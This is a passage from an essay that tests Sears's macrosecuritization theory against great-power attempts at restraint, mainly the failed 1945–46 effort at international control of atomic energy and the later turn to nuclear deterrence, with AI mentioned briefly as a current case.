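This argument implies that failure is likely from the start. Joint restraint needs the humanity framing to prevail in every great power at about the same time, and one government that prefers the national framing can prevent it, because the others will not disarm alone. If each government were equally likely to adopt either framing, independently of the rest, two powers would both choose the humanity framing one time in four, and three would all do so one time in eight. Real governments influence each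 other, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that the humanity framing could be as persuasive as the national one and still usually fail to produce joint restraint.

### What decides which framing prevails

A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, criticizes securitization theory as underdeveloped and its treatment of rhetoric as apolitical. Sears put politics back into the theory with three variables: the stability of the international distribution of power, the power and interests of domestic securitizing actors, and political leaders' beliefs about threats. These run from the international system through the state to the individual, as in neoclassical realism, which holds that international pressures affect foreign policy only after passing through domestic politics and leaders' perceptions. Sears had published a review of that school in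 2017.

A researcher can test the three variables only by measuring each one separately from the outcome.

Shifts in the **distribution of power** can discourage agreement. A rising state can expect better terms if it waits, and a declining one may fear that an agreement will make its losses permanent. A new weapon adds uncertainty because the first state to master it might gain a lasting lead. A researcher would measure this variable by tracking each power's share of military spending, industrial output and relevant weapons before a decision. Intelligence forecasts also matter because leaders respond to the changes they expect.

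The variable would be weakened by cases where great powers agreed on restraint while power was shifting quickly, or refused it while power was stable. Climate policy in the 1990s looks like the second kind. The United States had no serious rival, yet it never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. Senators objected that the limits would not apply to China and other developing countries, but the cost to American industry was at least as important. Sears's second variable could account for the refusal, though great power rivalry would then explain little of the failure.

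**Domestic securitizing actors** include scientists, military officers, diplomats, weapons laboratories and companies. Their audience is the state, meaning the presidents, cabinets and legislators who can commit it. Evidence of the actors' power would come from attendance lists, access to classified information, the authorship of policy papers, and the budgets that depended on the result. A researcher should collect it without looking at who won, because it is easy to call the winners powerful afterwards. If a government accepted restraint over the united opposition of its armed forces and weapons laboratories, that would cast serious doubt on whether this variable matters.

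Secrecy also affects the contest. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, argues that abstract claims about a threat meet little resistance when people have no direct experience to contradict them. A state that moves development into classified programmes creates the conditions in which such claims succeed. National securitization would then strengthen itself, since it calls for secrecy, and secrecy excludes many of the people who could challenge it.

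**Leaders' beliefs.** Sears wrote that macrosecuritization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". A leader can therefore take nuclear war very seriously and still choose an arms race. Public speeches are poor evidence of leaders' beliefs because they are the framing that those beliefs are supposed to explain. Khrushchev's remark to the American peace envoy, for example, shows little about which danger worried him more. Minutes, diaries and private letters are better sources.

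Leaders' beliefs would be a less credible explanation if policy stayed the same when leaders with opposite views succeeded one another. American nuclear policy provides some evidence of such continuity, since even in his Prague speech Obama promised to keep an effective arsenal as long as nuclear weapons exist.

The theory is easiest to test when all three variables predict the same outcome. When they conflict, a researcher has to decide beforehand which one should count most, or the theory will fit any result.

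### The three case studies

Sears studied three cases in detail: the attempt to place atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972), and artificial intelligence from 2014. He looked more briefly at seven other issues, including the ozone layer and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. According to Belfield's summary, the great powers agreed on extraordinary action over nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not over international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or artificial intelligence.

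The three main cases suit a theory of great power politics because in each, experts warned that a technology in which powerful states had an interest endangered humankind. The United States and the Soviet Union were the main rivals in the first two cases, but the outcomes differed, so rivalry does not always prevent agreement. The third case involves the United States and China, and it tests whether the theory holds outside the US-Soviet rivalry, which provides most of its evidence.

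Detailed case studies are also good for establishing the order of events. A researcher with access to the records can see who put a proposal to a president, which arguments the president accepted, and whether the decision came before or after a quarrel with the other side. A statistical comparison of many treaties would miss most of this.

But three cases cannot separate the effects of three variables. Even if each variable took only two values, there would be eight possible combinations, and Sears's cases cover at most three of them. The atomic energy and biological weapons cases also differed in more than framing. Atomic bombs had just been used to end a war, whereas the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because officials doubted their military value. And the AI case had no final outcome when Sears defended his dissertation, a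 month before the release of ChatGPT made AI a regular concern of governments.

Belfield objects to Sears's list of successes. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Sears's definition of success requires the danger to fall, so this case is a doubtful success. Without it, none of the three main cases would be a clear success, and the study could show how efforts fail but could not compare failure with success.

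Belfield also objects that Sears omits the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit anti-ballistic missiles, which are designed to shoot down incoming warheads. Belfield considers this an excellent example of great power consensus. It is an awkward example for Sears because the reasoning behind it was largely national. Each government wanted its own missiles to be able to reach the other country so that its threat of retaliation remained believable. National securitization can therefore lead to mutual restraint when each side's safety depends on what the other side does. Sears could answer that the treaty left both populations exposed to annihilation, which is true, but he would then have to distinguish restraint that protects humankind from restraint that only makes rivalry more stable.

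### Is the framing a cause of rivalry or a symptom?

Sears wrote that the two narratives "shape the thinking and action of the great powers". Alternatively, governments may become rivals for other reasons and then describe every important technology in the language of rivalry. If so, a better argument on behalf of humankind would change very little.

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, would expect this failure. In "War and International Politics" (*International Security*), John Mearsheimer attributes the return of security competition among China, Russia and the United States to the end of unipolarity, the period in which the United States had no equal. His explanation doesn't require a change in framing. *High vs. Low AGI* gives a less strict version, in which strategic competition "primes audiences" to accept security claims in one area after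 another. Sears's own first variable is the distribution of power, so his theory already includes part of the realist explanation.

Some scholars who share Sears's aims give more weight to great power competition. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) treats it as an obstacle to existential security because it makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely, and therefore recommends restoring relations between the great powers and moving towards "common security". This order of priorities implies that better relations lead to a humanity-centred policy at least as much as such a policy leads to better relations.

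The same rivals, however, treated smallpox as a common threat. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate it, and the United States became one of the main supporters, even though the two countries were competing almost everywhere else. Soviet military scientists meanwhile worked on smallpox as a weapon, so one government treated the same virus as both a common threat and a military asset. Rivalry evidently does not determine how a state will treat every danger, although it is easier to cooperate against a disease than to give up a weapon that others might keep.

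Changes over time also support Sears's argument, though less than they first appear to. Diez (2023) contrasts the humanitarian and cooperative language that many governments used after the Cold War with today's language, in which "the Other" is again a standard existential threat. Diez calls this kind of securitization regressive. The language did change, but the change coincided with China's economic rise and Russia's military recovery, so Mearsheimer could cite the same history for his own argument.

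Two further explanations do not depend on either side of this dispute. Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear-armed states resist disarmament partly because of ontological security, the need for a stable sense of who one is. A government that has relied on the weapons for decades has built routines and an identity around them, and it may keep them even without pressure from a rival. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, compare nuclear weapons with climate change and conclude that policy makers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" global threats. A danger that seems permanent lacks the deadline that an emergency needs. Both explanations account for long periods of inaction better than Sears's theory, which better explains sudden decisions to compete.

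The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Sears made. Rivalry makes the national framing easier to believe, and the framing then affects which technologies become part of the rivalry and which remedies officials are willing to consider. The framing can also strengthen the rivalry. If one government hides a weapon from another for fear of future conflict, the second has a reason to distrust the first. Its reaction then appears to confirm the original fear, and each government can sincerely say it is only responding to the other.

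In a sequence like this, the order of events matters more than a general account of causes. A researcher would need to know when officials first described the technology in national terms, what they knew at the time about the other side's intentions, and whether anyone with influence had proposed an alternative. Sears's first case is the best place to look, because Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to keep the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union while it was still their ally.

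## Why did international control of atomic energy fail in 1946?

Roosevelt and Churchill's agreement on secrecy was their answer to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on its "international control". The phrase meant joint regulation of atomic weapons and of the science and materials behind them. Bohr expected an arms race after the war without such an agreement, though he did not say how control would work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Bohr thought the meeting with Roosevelt had gone well. But Roosevelt came away suspecting that Bohr was a security risk, and Churchill considered him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". In September the two leaders wrote that the suggestion of informing the world, to reach an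 agreement on control, "is not accepted". Churchill gave the American secretary of war a copy of the note during the Potsdam conference in July 1945, with the letter *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Vannevar Bush and James B. Conant, who directed American wartime research, gave similar advice before the end of that month. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the American lead might last three or four years and that security would have to come from international agreement. They wanted to share the basic science with all countries, keep only manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international organization carry out inspections.

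Manhattan Project scientists had also begun to argue for world control of atomic energy before the first test in July 1945, as Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* recounts. Some wanted a world government that alone would own atomic weapons, while more pragmatic colleagues wanted international control without a world state. In reports of November 1944 and June 1945, they made the practical argument that physicists everywhere knew the basic science, so there was no "atomic secret" to keep, and the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years. After Hiroshima they could say this in public, and about thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby.

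On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada adopted the core of the argument for international control. They declared that the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", that there was no adequate defence against it, and that no nation could keep a monopoly of it. If all three claims are true, a country cannot protect itself through defences, secrecy or a head start, and only agreement is left. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) called the claim about monopoly perhaps the most controversial. That claim also made the matter urgent, because someone who expected the monopoly to last twenty years had little reason to hurry.

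### Stimson's change of mind

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected a long monopoly. In April 1945 he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that if the United States kept its lead, it would be much safer and world peace would be more likely. This is national securitization in Sears's sense, but Groves thought American superiority would also benefit the world.

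Stimson was also wary at first. In a July 1945 paper for Truman, he doubted that the United States could safely share the bomb with the Soviet Union until that country had a freer constitution. Seven weeks later Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dropped the condition. He now thought that Soviet leaders would resent it and that the delay would do more harm than an early approach. If the United States went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", their distrust would grow and they would work harder on a bomb of their own. Stimson admitted that talking to them might help them build one a little sooner. He cared less about whether they took four years or twenty than about whether they would be "willing and cooperative partners" by then.

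Stimson proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would impound the bombs it had, and none of the three governments would use one unless all of them agreed. He wanted Washington to make this offer directly, with British support, because he thought the Soviet government would not take seriously a proposal from a group of smaller nations.

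Stimson proposed an ordinary bargain between great powers, but he justified it as necessary for the survival of civilization. He wrote that if the bomb had been just another weapon, the United States could have relied on secrecy and military superiority, as it had with poison gas, but he thought the bomb was too revolutionary for that. The secretary of war was thus weighing the two framings that Sears later described, and he chose the humanity-centred one.

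Truman's cabinet discussed Stimson's proposal on 21 September, just before Stimson retired. Robert Patterson, the acting secretary of war, supported it in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. But some who attended believed Stimson wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb itself. Zaidi and Dafoe blame this misunderstanding partly on the memorandum, which did not explain the proposal clearly, and partly on colleagues who knew little about the subject. They also think Stimson's approaching retirement may have made it easier for him to recommend something so bold.

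Truman never made the offer in that form, but by the end of the year the government had a more elaborate one. Secretary of State James Byrnes had expected the bomb to make Soviet diplomats more accommodating. When it did not, he took up a plan by Bush to move in stages from shared science to inspections and finally to the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. In November even Groves joined Bush in recommending a voluntary American step that would make bomb material unusable in weapons "without a period of preparation", to remove the threat of sudden attack. At a conference in Moscow in December, the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946.

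### An authority to own the dangerous work

On 7 January, without waiting for the General Assembly, Byrnes had formed a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, to work out what the United States should propose. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, was the only consultant who knew the physics well, and he taught the others. The consultants began with very different views and expected only to list options, but after about seven weeks they agreed unanimously on a plan, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

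The consultants decided that inspecting national programmes would not work, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive's copy of their text) uses uranium ore to show why. If every country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors must find out what each one does with its ore. If only an international body may own or mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its owner intends, so inspectors only have to discover that it exists.

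The consultants applied this reasoning to every activity that could lead directly to a bomb. An Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run less dangerous reactors under licence. The authority would place its plants in several countries to create a "strategic balance". If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would see this as a clear sign of aggression and could take over the plants on theirs. The plan relied on this early warning, and the consultants deliberately proposed no penalties.

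One part of the plan depended on Oppenheimer's belief that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, a variant of the same element, so that the fuel would still produce power but could not explode. This would have allowed countries to run their own reactors safely. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the added isotope with a large effort. Other scientists, and Groves, soon attacked the idea as impractical, and later experience has not supported it.

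The transition from American monopoly to international ownership posed a greater political problem. The consultants accepted that the monopoly could not last and that in the end no country would own atomic weapons. But they reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", because the existing plants would still be in the United States. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, Bush and Conant, added in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or by any particular date. The committee estimated that the early disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by as much as a year.

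These assurances made the plan acceptable to cautious officials in Washington, but from Moscow they looked like a promise that the United States would go on building bombs while other countries opened their mines to inspection.

### Baruch and Gromyko

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress respected, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and altered their plan. His speech to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", meaning the living and the dead. He told the delegates that they represented the peoples of the world as well as their governments, and that they had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction".

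Baruch's proposal was a securitizing move on behalf of humankind, made by the representative of the only country that had the weapon. He appealed to humanity to justify international control, but tied the timetable to national security. He said that a country would need more than words before it gave up "any winning weapons". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after an adequate system of control was working effectively, with punishments in place.

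Baruch's biggest change was to enforcement. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations, with no veto for the permanent members of the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes automatic punishment as a step far beyond what Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Baruch argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which was too little time for a long debate.

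Baruch was less original in putting control before disarmament. The consultants had also wanted the authority to begin with raw materials and would have let American production continue into the transition. But they left the schedule to be negotiated, whereas Baruch made effective control a condition for giving up the bomb.

The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, admired Baruch's speech but wanted "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the facts. Critics in Washington were more worried about the terms. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Wallace also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the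 others would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). All parties would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and countries that had them would destroy them within three months. Violations would be a "crime against humanity", which each country would punish under its own laws. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a July newspaper report from Papers Past, Gromyko asked why countries should build up stockpiles if everyone agreed that atomic energy should be used only to benefit mankind. In the same debate, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, listed earlier weapons bans that had failed, starting with the ban on poisoning wells.

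Gromyko later explained that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto, could also impose sanctions. But he resisted the American emphasis on inspection. "No inspection could guarantee peace and security", he told a committee at the end of July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

| Proposal | First step | American bombs | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|
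| Stimson, September 1945 | The three powers stop making bombs | Impounded in the United States, with no use unless all three agree | Not specified |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | An international authority takes control of raw materials | Given up at a later stage, on a date to be negotiated | Warning, after which other countries can arm |
| Baruch, June 1946 | The authority surveys and takes control of raw materials | Given up once controls and punishments are in force | Swift punishment that no country can veto |
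| Gromyko, June 1946 | All countries ban the weapons | Destroyed within three months | National courts, and sanctions subject to veto |

Baruch and Gromyko both claimed to speak for humankind, but each wanted the other's country to make its main concession first. The United States would have kept its bombs until the Soviet Union had opened its territory to inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it allowed inspectors in. By the summer of 1946, neither government trusted the other to complete the exchange, so neither would go first.

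### The vote

The positions moved closer in the autumn, at least on paper. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway (Wilson Center), traces the Soviet side through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who was advising the delegation, complained that the Soviet Union looked as if it opposed verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control" was necessary. On 7 November Molotov proposed that the Soviet offer also include inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later. Baruch's final recommendations, as Gromyko summarized them in a cable (Wilson Center, 1946), included a ban on atomic weapons as an essential but not sufficient part of any agreement.

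Each side had now accepted something that the other considered essential, but they still disagreed about the order of steps and the veto. Gromyko had stayed out of the discussions since 17 December, saying he needed more time to study the proposals. On 30 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's recommendations, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The next day the chairman sent the report to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the plan had no prospect of adoption. Delegates kept meeting, and in May 1948 they formally reported a stalemate.

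### The three variables in Washington

Sears expected an unstable **distribution of power** to help the national framing, and in 1946 it was very unstable. The United States had a new weapon but was rapidly sending its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union kept about 175 divisions. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, observes that Washington tried to use the bomb as a substitute for troops. Giving up the bomb therefore seemed to mean leaving Western Europe undefended.

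But people who agreed that power was shifting drew opposite conclusions, depending on how fast they thought it was shifting. Bush and Conant expected the monopoly to end soon and wanted an agreement while the United States still had something to offer. Groves, who from November 1945 usually estimated that it would last twenty years, saw no need to concede anything. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, somewhat later than Bush and Conant had predicted but many years before Groves's date. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a calculation that Soviet national output in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which suggests that Groves's confidence was unwarranted even at the time.

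**Domestic securitizing actors** help explain why Groves's estimate prevailed. Groves decided who could see the relevant information and could dismiss critics as uninformed. His forecast rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he would not discuss. Secrecy rules kept scientists who thought the Soviet Union could find its own ore from arguing the point freely. They had public prestige but little access to the president, who called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after a meeting in October 1945.

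In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had obtained atomic information in Canada and the United States. Groves may have been the source of the reports, which strengthened those who wanted the armed forces to run atomic energy at home. The scientists spent much of that year fighting for a civilian agency, which left them less time for the international plan. Domestic politics also affected who would write the American terms, since Truman chose Baruch mainly to satisfy Congress and conservative opinion.

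The evidence for **leaders' beliefs** is the strongest, because opinions changed within months while the weapon and the number of states that had it stayed the same. Byrnes and Truman became less willing to negotiate in the first half of 1946, as Soviet policy towards Turkey and Iran alarmed them. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks. These people had become more afraid of the Soviet Union, as one would expect from Sears's argument, and there is no sign that they had become less afraid of the bomb.

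Zaidi and Dafoe find it unclear how committed Truman was to international control in early 1946, and he may have allowed the proposal to go forward partly because the public expected one.

### The three variables in Moscow

The distribution of power gave Stalin strong reasons to refuse. An agreement that let the United States keep its bombs through the early stages would have put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, and the Soviet government expected the United States to dominate any international authority. Skobel'tsyn thought that such a body would probably be American in practice. Most members of the United Nations usually sided with Washington, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection there.

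Domestic actors explain much less in the Soviet case than in the American one. Stalin made the decisions himself, and Soviet scientists had no public movement or independent press. Skobel'tsyn's advice affected how the delegation presented its position, but there is no sign it changed Stalin's aims. The lack of independent domestic actors does explain why nobody in Moscow could campaign openly for the humanity framing.

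The evidence about Stalin's beliefs supports the same conclusion as the evidence about power. In August 1945 he ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on historians of the Soviet Union, write that he seems to have feared neither the bomb's effects nor an arms race, and that he opposed letting foreign inspectors in. The Wilson Center reports that forty years later Gromyko had no doubt Stalin would have refused to abandon the Soviet bomb. Gromyko's recollection is late and he had a reputation to protect, but the crash programme supports it.

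This fits Sears's theory, but it does not show which variable mattered most. In Moscow, power and belief both favoured refusal, so either might have been enough. Washington is a better test of the theory, because people there faced the same distribution of power but disagreed, and some changed their minds.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that Stalin would have built the bomb whatever anyone offered. His crash programme began months before Washington had a detailed proposal, and it continued throughout the negotiations. If this is right, the struggle between framings in Washington shaped the American offer but not the outcome, because Moscow would have refused any offer.

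The order of events also fits Stimson's view, however. The Western Allies had hidden the bomb from the Soviet Union, their ally, for years, and Truman avoided a clear discussion of it at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. Hiroshima then led Stalin to speed up the Soviet programme. The secrecy may have made him more determined. But the Soviet Union already had a bomb project and had been spying on the American one, so an earlier and franker approach would have had to overcome existing plans.

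Muddled policymaking damaged the American effort. In November 1945 Bush complained to Stimson that he had "never participated in anything that was so completely unorganized or so irregular". Byrnes offended senators by excluding them from atomic diplomacy. Baruch relied on friends who knew little about atomic energy, and he emphasized the veto so heavily that he had little room to compromise on it. Wu adds that American officials depended too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. Better organization would have produced a clearer and perhaps more generous offer, but it seems unlikely to have persuaded Stalin to admit inspectors.

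Secrecy was partly a result of the national framing, so it is not really a separate explanation. It also distorted officials' view of what they would be giving up. In January 1946 a military planning committee assumed it would have 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had fewer than ten. In 1947 Truman was visibly shocked to learn how small the stockpile was. A production halt like the one Stimson had proposed would have reduced immediate military strength less than almost anyone in the government believed.

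The **difficulty of inspection** is a stronger alternative to Sears's explanation, because it would have remained even if both governments had sincerely wanted an agreement. To reassure the United States, inspectors would have needed to travel widely enough to find a hidden programme, but a map of Soviet mines, laboratories and factories could also have served as a list of targets. This concern was realistic, since several American generals favoured a preventive attack in the late 1940s, and military planners struggled to select targets because they knew so little about the Soviet Union. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or suffer atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

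The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had tried to make inspection easier by giving the dangerous work to an international authority, so that violations would be easier to recognize. But foreign officials would have had to survey Soviet territory for uranium and run plants there, which would have made the security problem worse for a government that feared attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

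This difficulty depends on the rivalry, since a country worries about inspectors only if it expects an attack. But it can prevent an agreement even when leaders accept the humanity framing, because believing that the bomb threatens everyone does not make it safe to reveal where one's laboratories are. Sears gives this too little weight.

### Was a different outcome within reach?

Zaidi and Dafoe find that the effort at international control was sincere at first. The consultants believed that their plan could work. Senior officials in the United States, then the only country with the bomb, seriously considered giving it up, and some who thought mainly in terms of national power were willing to support a proposal for international ownership. By the middle of 1946, however, both American officials and the Soviet government were negotiating largely for propaganda purposes.

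But this support was shallow. In polls from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent expected other countries to discover it. The following month, 67 per cent favoured an agreement among the major countries never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17 per cent supported control through the Security Council. Many people accepted the claim that the bomb threatened everyone without accepting what international control would require of their own country.

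Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than were needed to produce it. Clearer American policymaking would probably have made no difference. They list much larger changes that might have, such as a Soviet Union content with a junior position, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or equal military strength on both sides. They also cite one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, more accommodating leaders might have come to power. They acknowledge that they rely on a single case and that historians have studied the Soviet side less than the American. The newer cables support their judgment, because Stalin was accepting the language of control while his scientists were building a bomb.

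International ownership of atomic energy was therefore almost certainly out of reach by June 1946, and probably earlier. Stimson's smaller bargain is harder to judge because nobody offered it. The United States could have proposed it to Moscow in September 1945, before the quarrels over Iran and Turkey and the spy scandal. It would have stopped American production at once, which neither later American plan did. But it had no safeguards, so each government would have had to trust the others not to build bombs secretly. Given what Stalin had ordered in August, the Soviet programme would most likely have continued. The best argument for the offer is that the United States had little to lose by making it, since it could have resumed production at any time.

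The case also makes it hard to treat the two framings as rivals, one of which must win, because Stimson, the consultants, Baruch and Gromyko all used both. Their language is a poor guide to what they were willing to do. A better guide is which country each wanted to take the first risk, and only Stimson asked his own government to begin at the same time as the others.

In August 1949, while the talks at the United Nations were still formally open, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The delegates suspended their discussions in November.

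## How did mutual annihilation become a national strategy?

On 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet atomic test, President Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission to work on a hydrogen bomb. The same day he asked the secretaries of state and defense to re-examine American objectives in light of the Soviet bomb. The review was also meant to settle whether the United States should change its position on international control. Paul Nitze, who headed the State Department's planning staff, led the drafting, and in April Truman received the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950).

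By the late 1960s, US strategy relied on being able to destroy Soviet society and accepted that the Soviet Union could do the same to the United States. American officials developed this strategy over two decades without having to deny the scientists' warning that nuclear war could end civilization.

### From the weapon to the Kremlin

In their declaration of November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada had treated the bomb itself as the danger, whoever held it. Nitze and his colleagues agreed about its effects. They wrote that every individual faced "the ever-present possibility of annihilation" if the conflict became a total war, and that "civilization itself" was at stake. But they saw the gravest threat in Soviet power, the "hostile designs" of Soviet leaders, and the Soviet system of government. In their view, the Soviet bomb made this threat more immediate without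 changing its character, and they counted American bombs as part of the protection against it.

This view made international control look much less attractive. Nitze's group argued that no control system could stop countries from making atomic weapons during a long war. At best, it could remove the weapons from peacetime arsenals and give notice of a violation. Reliable notice would require free access to the whole Soviet Union, which they thought incompatible with the Soviet system as it stood. They therefore saw no hope of an effective plan until there was "a genuine and drastic change in Soviet policies". Even if Moscow unexpectedly accepted effective controls on both atomic and conventional arms but changed nothing else, they wrote, the United States "would have to consider very carefully" whether to agree. In 1946 American officials had argued about the terms for giving up the bomb,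 but by 1950 these planners doubted that even good terms would be enough.

Because NSC 68 was top secret, its audience was the government itself. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* reports. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the report unnerved Truman and at first seemed likely to be forgotten. It took the war that began when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, which was fought without atomic weapons, to make the audience accept the report's argument. Truman approved its conclusions in September, and military spending roughly tripled within a few years.

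### Retaliation as protection

Nitze's group wanted more of almost every kind of force. The idea that atomic bombs could protect a country by staying unused came from Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, and was already available when the United States was working out its plan for international control. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) had circulated as a preliminary draft in February 1946, a month before the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

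Brodie accepted most of the scientists' claims, including that an enemy could destroy American cities in a day, that no specific defence was in sight, and that having more bombs than the enemy offered no real security. But he had little patience with commentators who concluded that modern man must be "obsolete or fully ripe for the millennium", a line that the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) quotes with approval. Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy*, his second chapter in the book, Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. Otherwise even the victor would suffer far more destruction than Germany had just suffered, and no victory would be worth that. He therefore thought the most urgent step was to guarantee that the United States could strike back after an attack. The main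 purpose of the military establishment had been to win wars, but Brodie wrote that "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

Brodie added that the threat of retaliation did not have to be certain, because "the prediction is more important than the fact". An attacker must weigh the gain from attacking against the loss from retaliation, multiplied by the chance that retaliation will come. If losing its cities would be a hundred times as great a loss as the possible gain, then any chance of retaliation above one in a hundred makes the expected loss larger than the gain. The worse the catastrophe, the smaller the chance needs to be. Brodie therefore argued that the threat would work because the bomb was so destructive, which was the reason the scientists had given for abolishing it.

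Brodie was open to international agreement. He said it did not much matter whether national or international power guaranteed retaliation, and he warned against defence policies that would spoil real chances for agreement. But a country could prepare to retaliate on its own, whereas international control depended on others. He also held control to a higher standard. A state that secretly broke a ban on the bomb would have a monopoly, which he considered one of the most disastrous situations imaginable, so a control system had to be "practically 100 per cent" effective, while retaliation needed only a good chance of happening. The different standards follow from his reasoning, but they made cooperation look riskier before anyone had compared the dangers of a failed treaty with those of failed deterrence.

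Eight years later John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced a version of this idea as American policy. He told the Council on Foreign Relations on 12 January 1954 that no local defence alone could contain "the mighty land power of the Communist world". The administration would therefore depend mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". TIME's *The New Focus* (1954) reprinted the passage ten weeks later, when the speech was still causing arguments. Brodie had written about responding to an atomic attack, but Dulles extended the threat to conventional attacks, so a border war might in principle lead to the destruction of Soviet cities.

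Money was an important reason. Bombers were cheaper than armies large enough to match the Soviet Union's. Dulles (1954), in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, complained that emergency measures were costly and superficial and left the initiative to the enemy. He wanted a policy for the "long haul", which TIME's *Massive Retaliatory Power* identified as a central difference from the previous policy. He closed by saying that the government did not plan "to shackle freedom to preserve freedom". The Loop's *Nuclear euphemisms*, an article on a political science blog, describes how American politicians presented deterrence as a peaceful way to protect the free world without turning it into a garrison state.

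It was never clear exactly what the audience had accepted. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau listed the official explanations in a March 1954 essay, which Teaching American History reproduces as *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954). Eisenhower said the doctrine was not new, Dulles said it was, and the military chiefs "set out to 'explain' it and ended by explaining it away". Congress funded the bombers despite these conflicting explanations.

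### How much destruction is enough?

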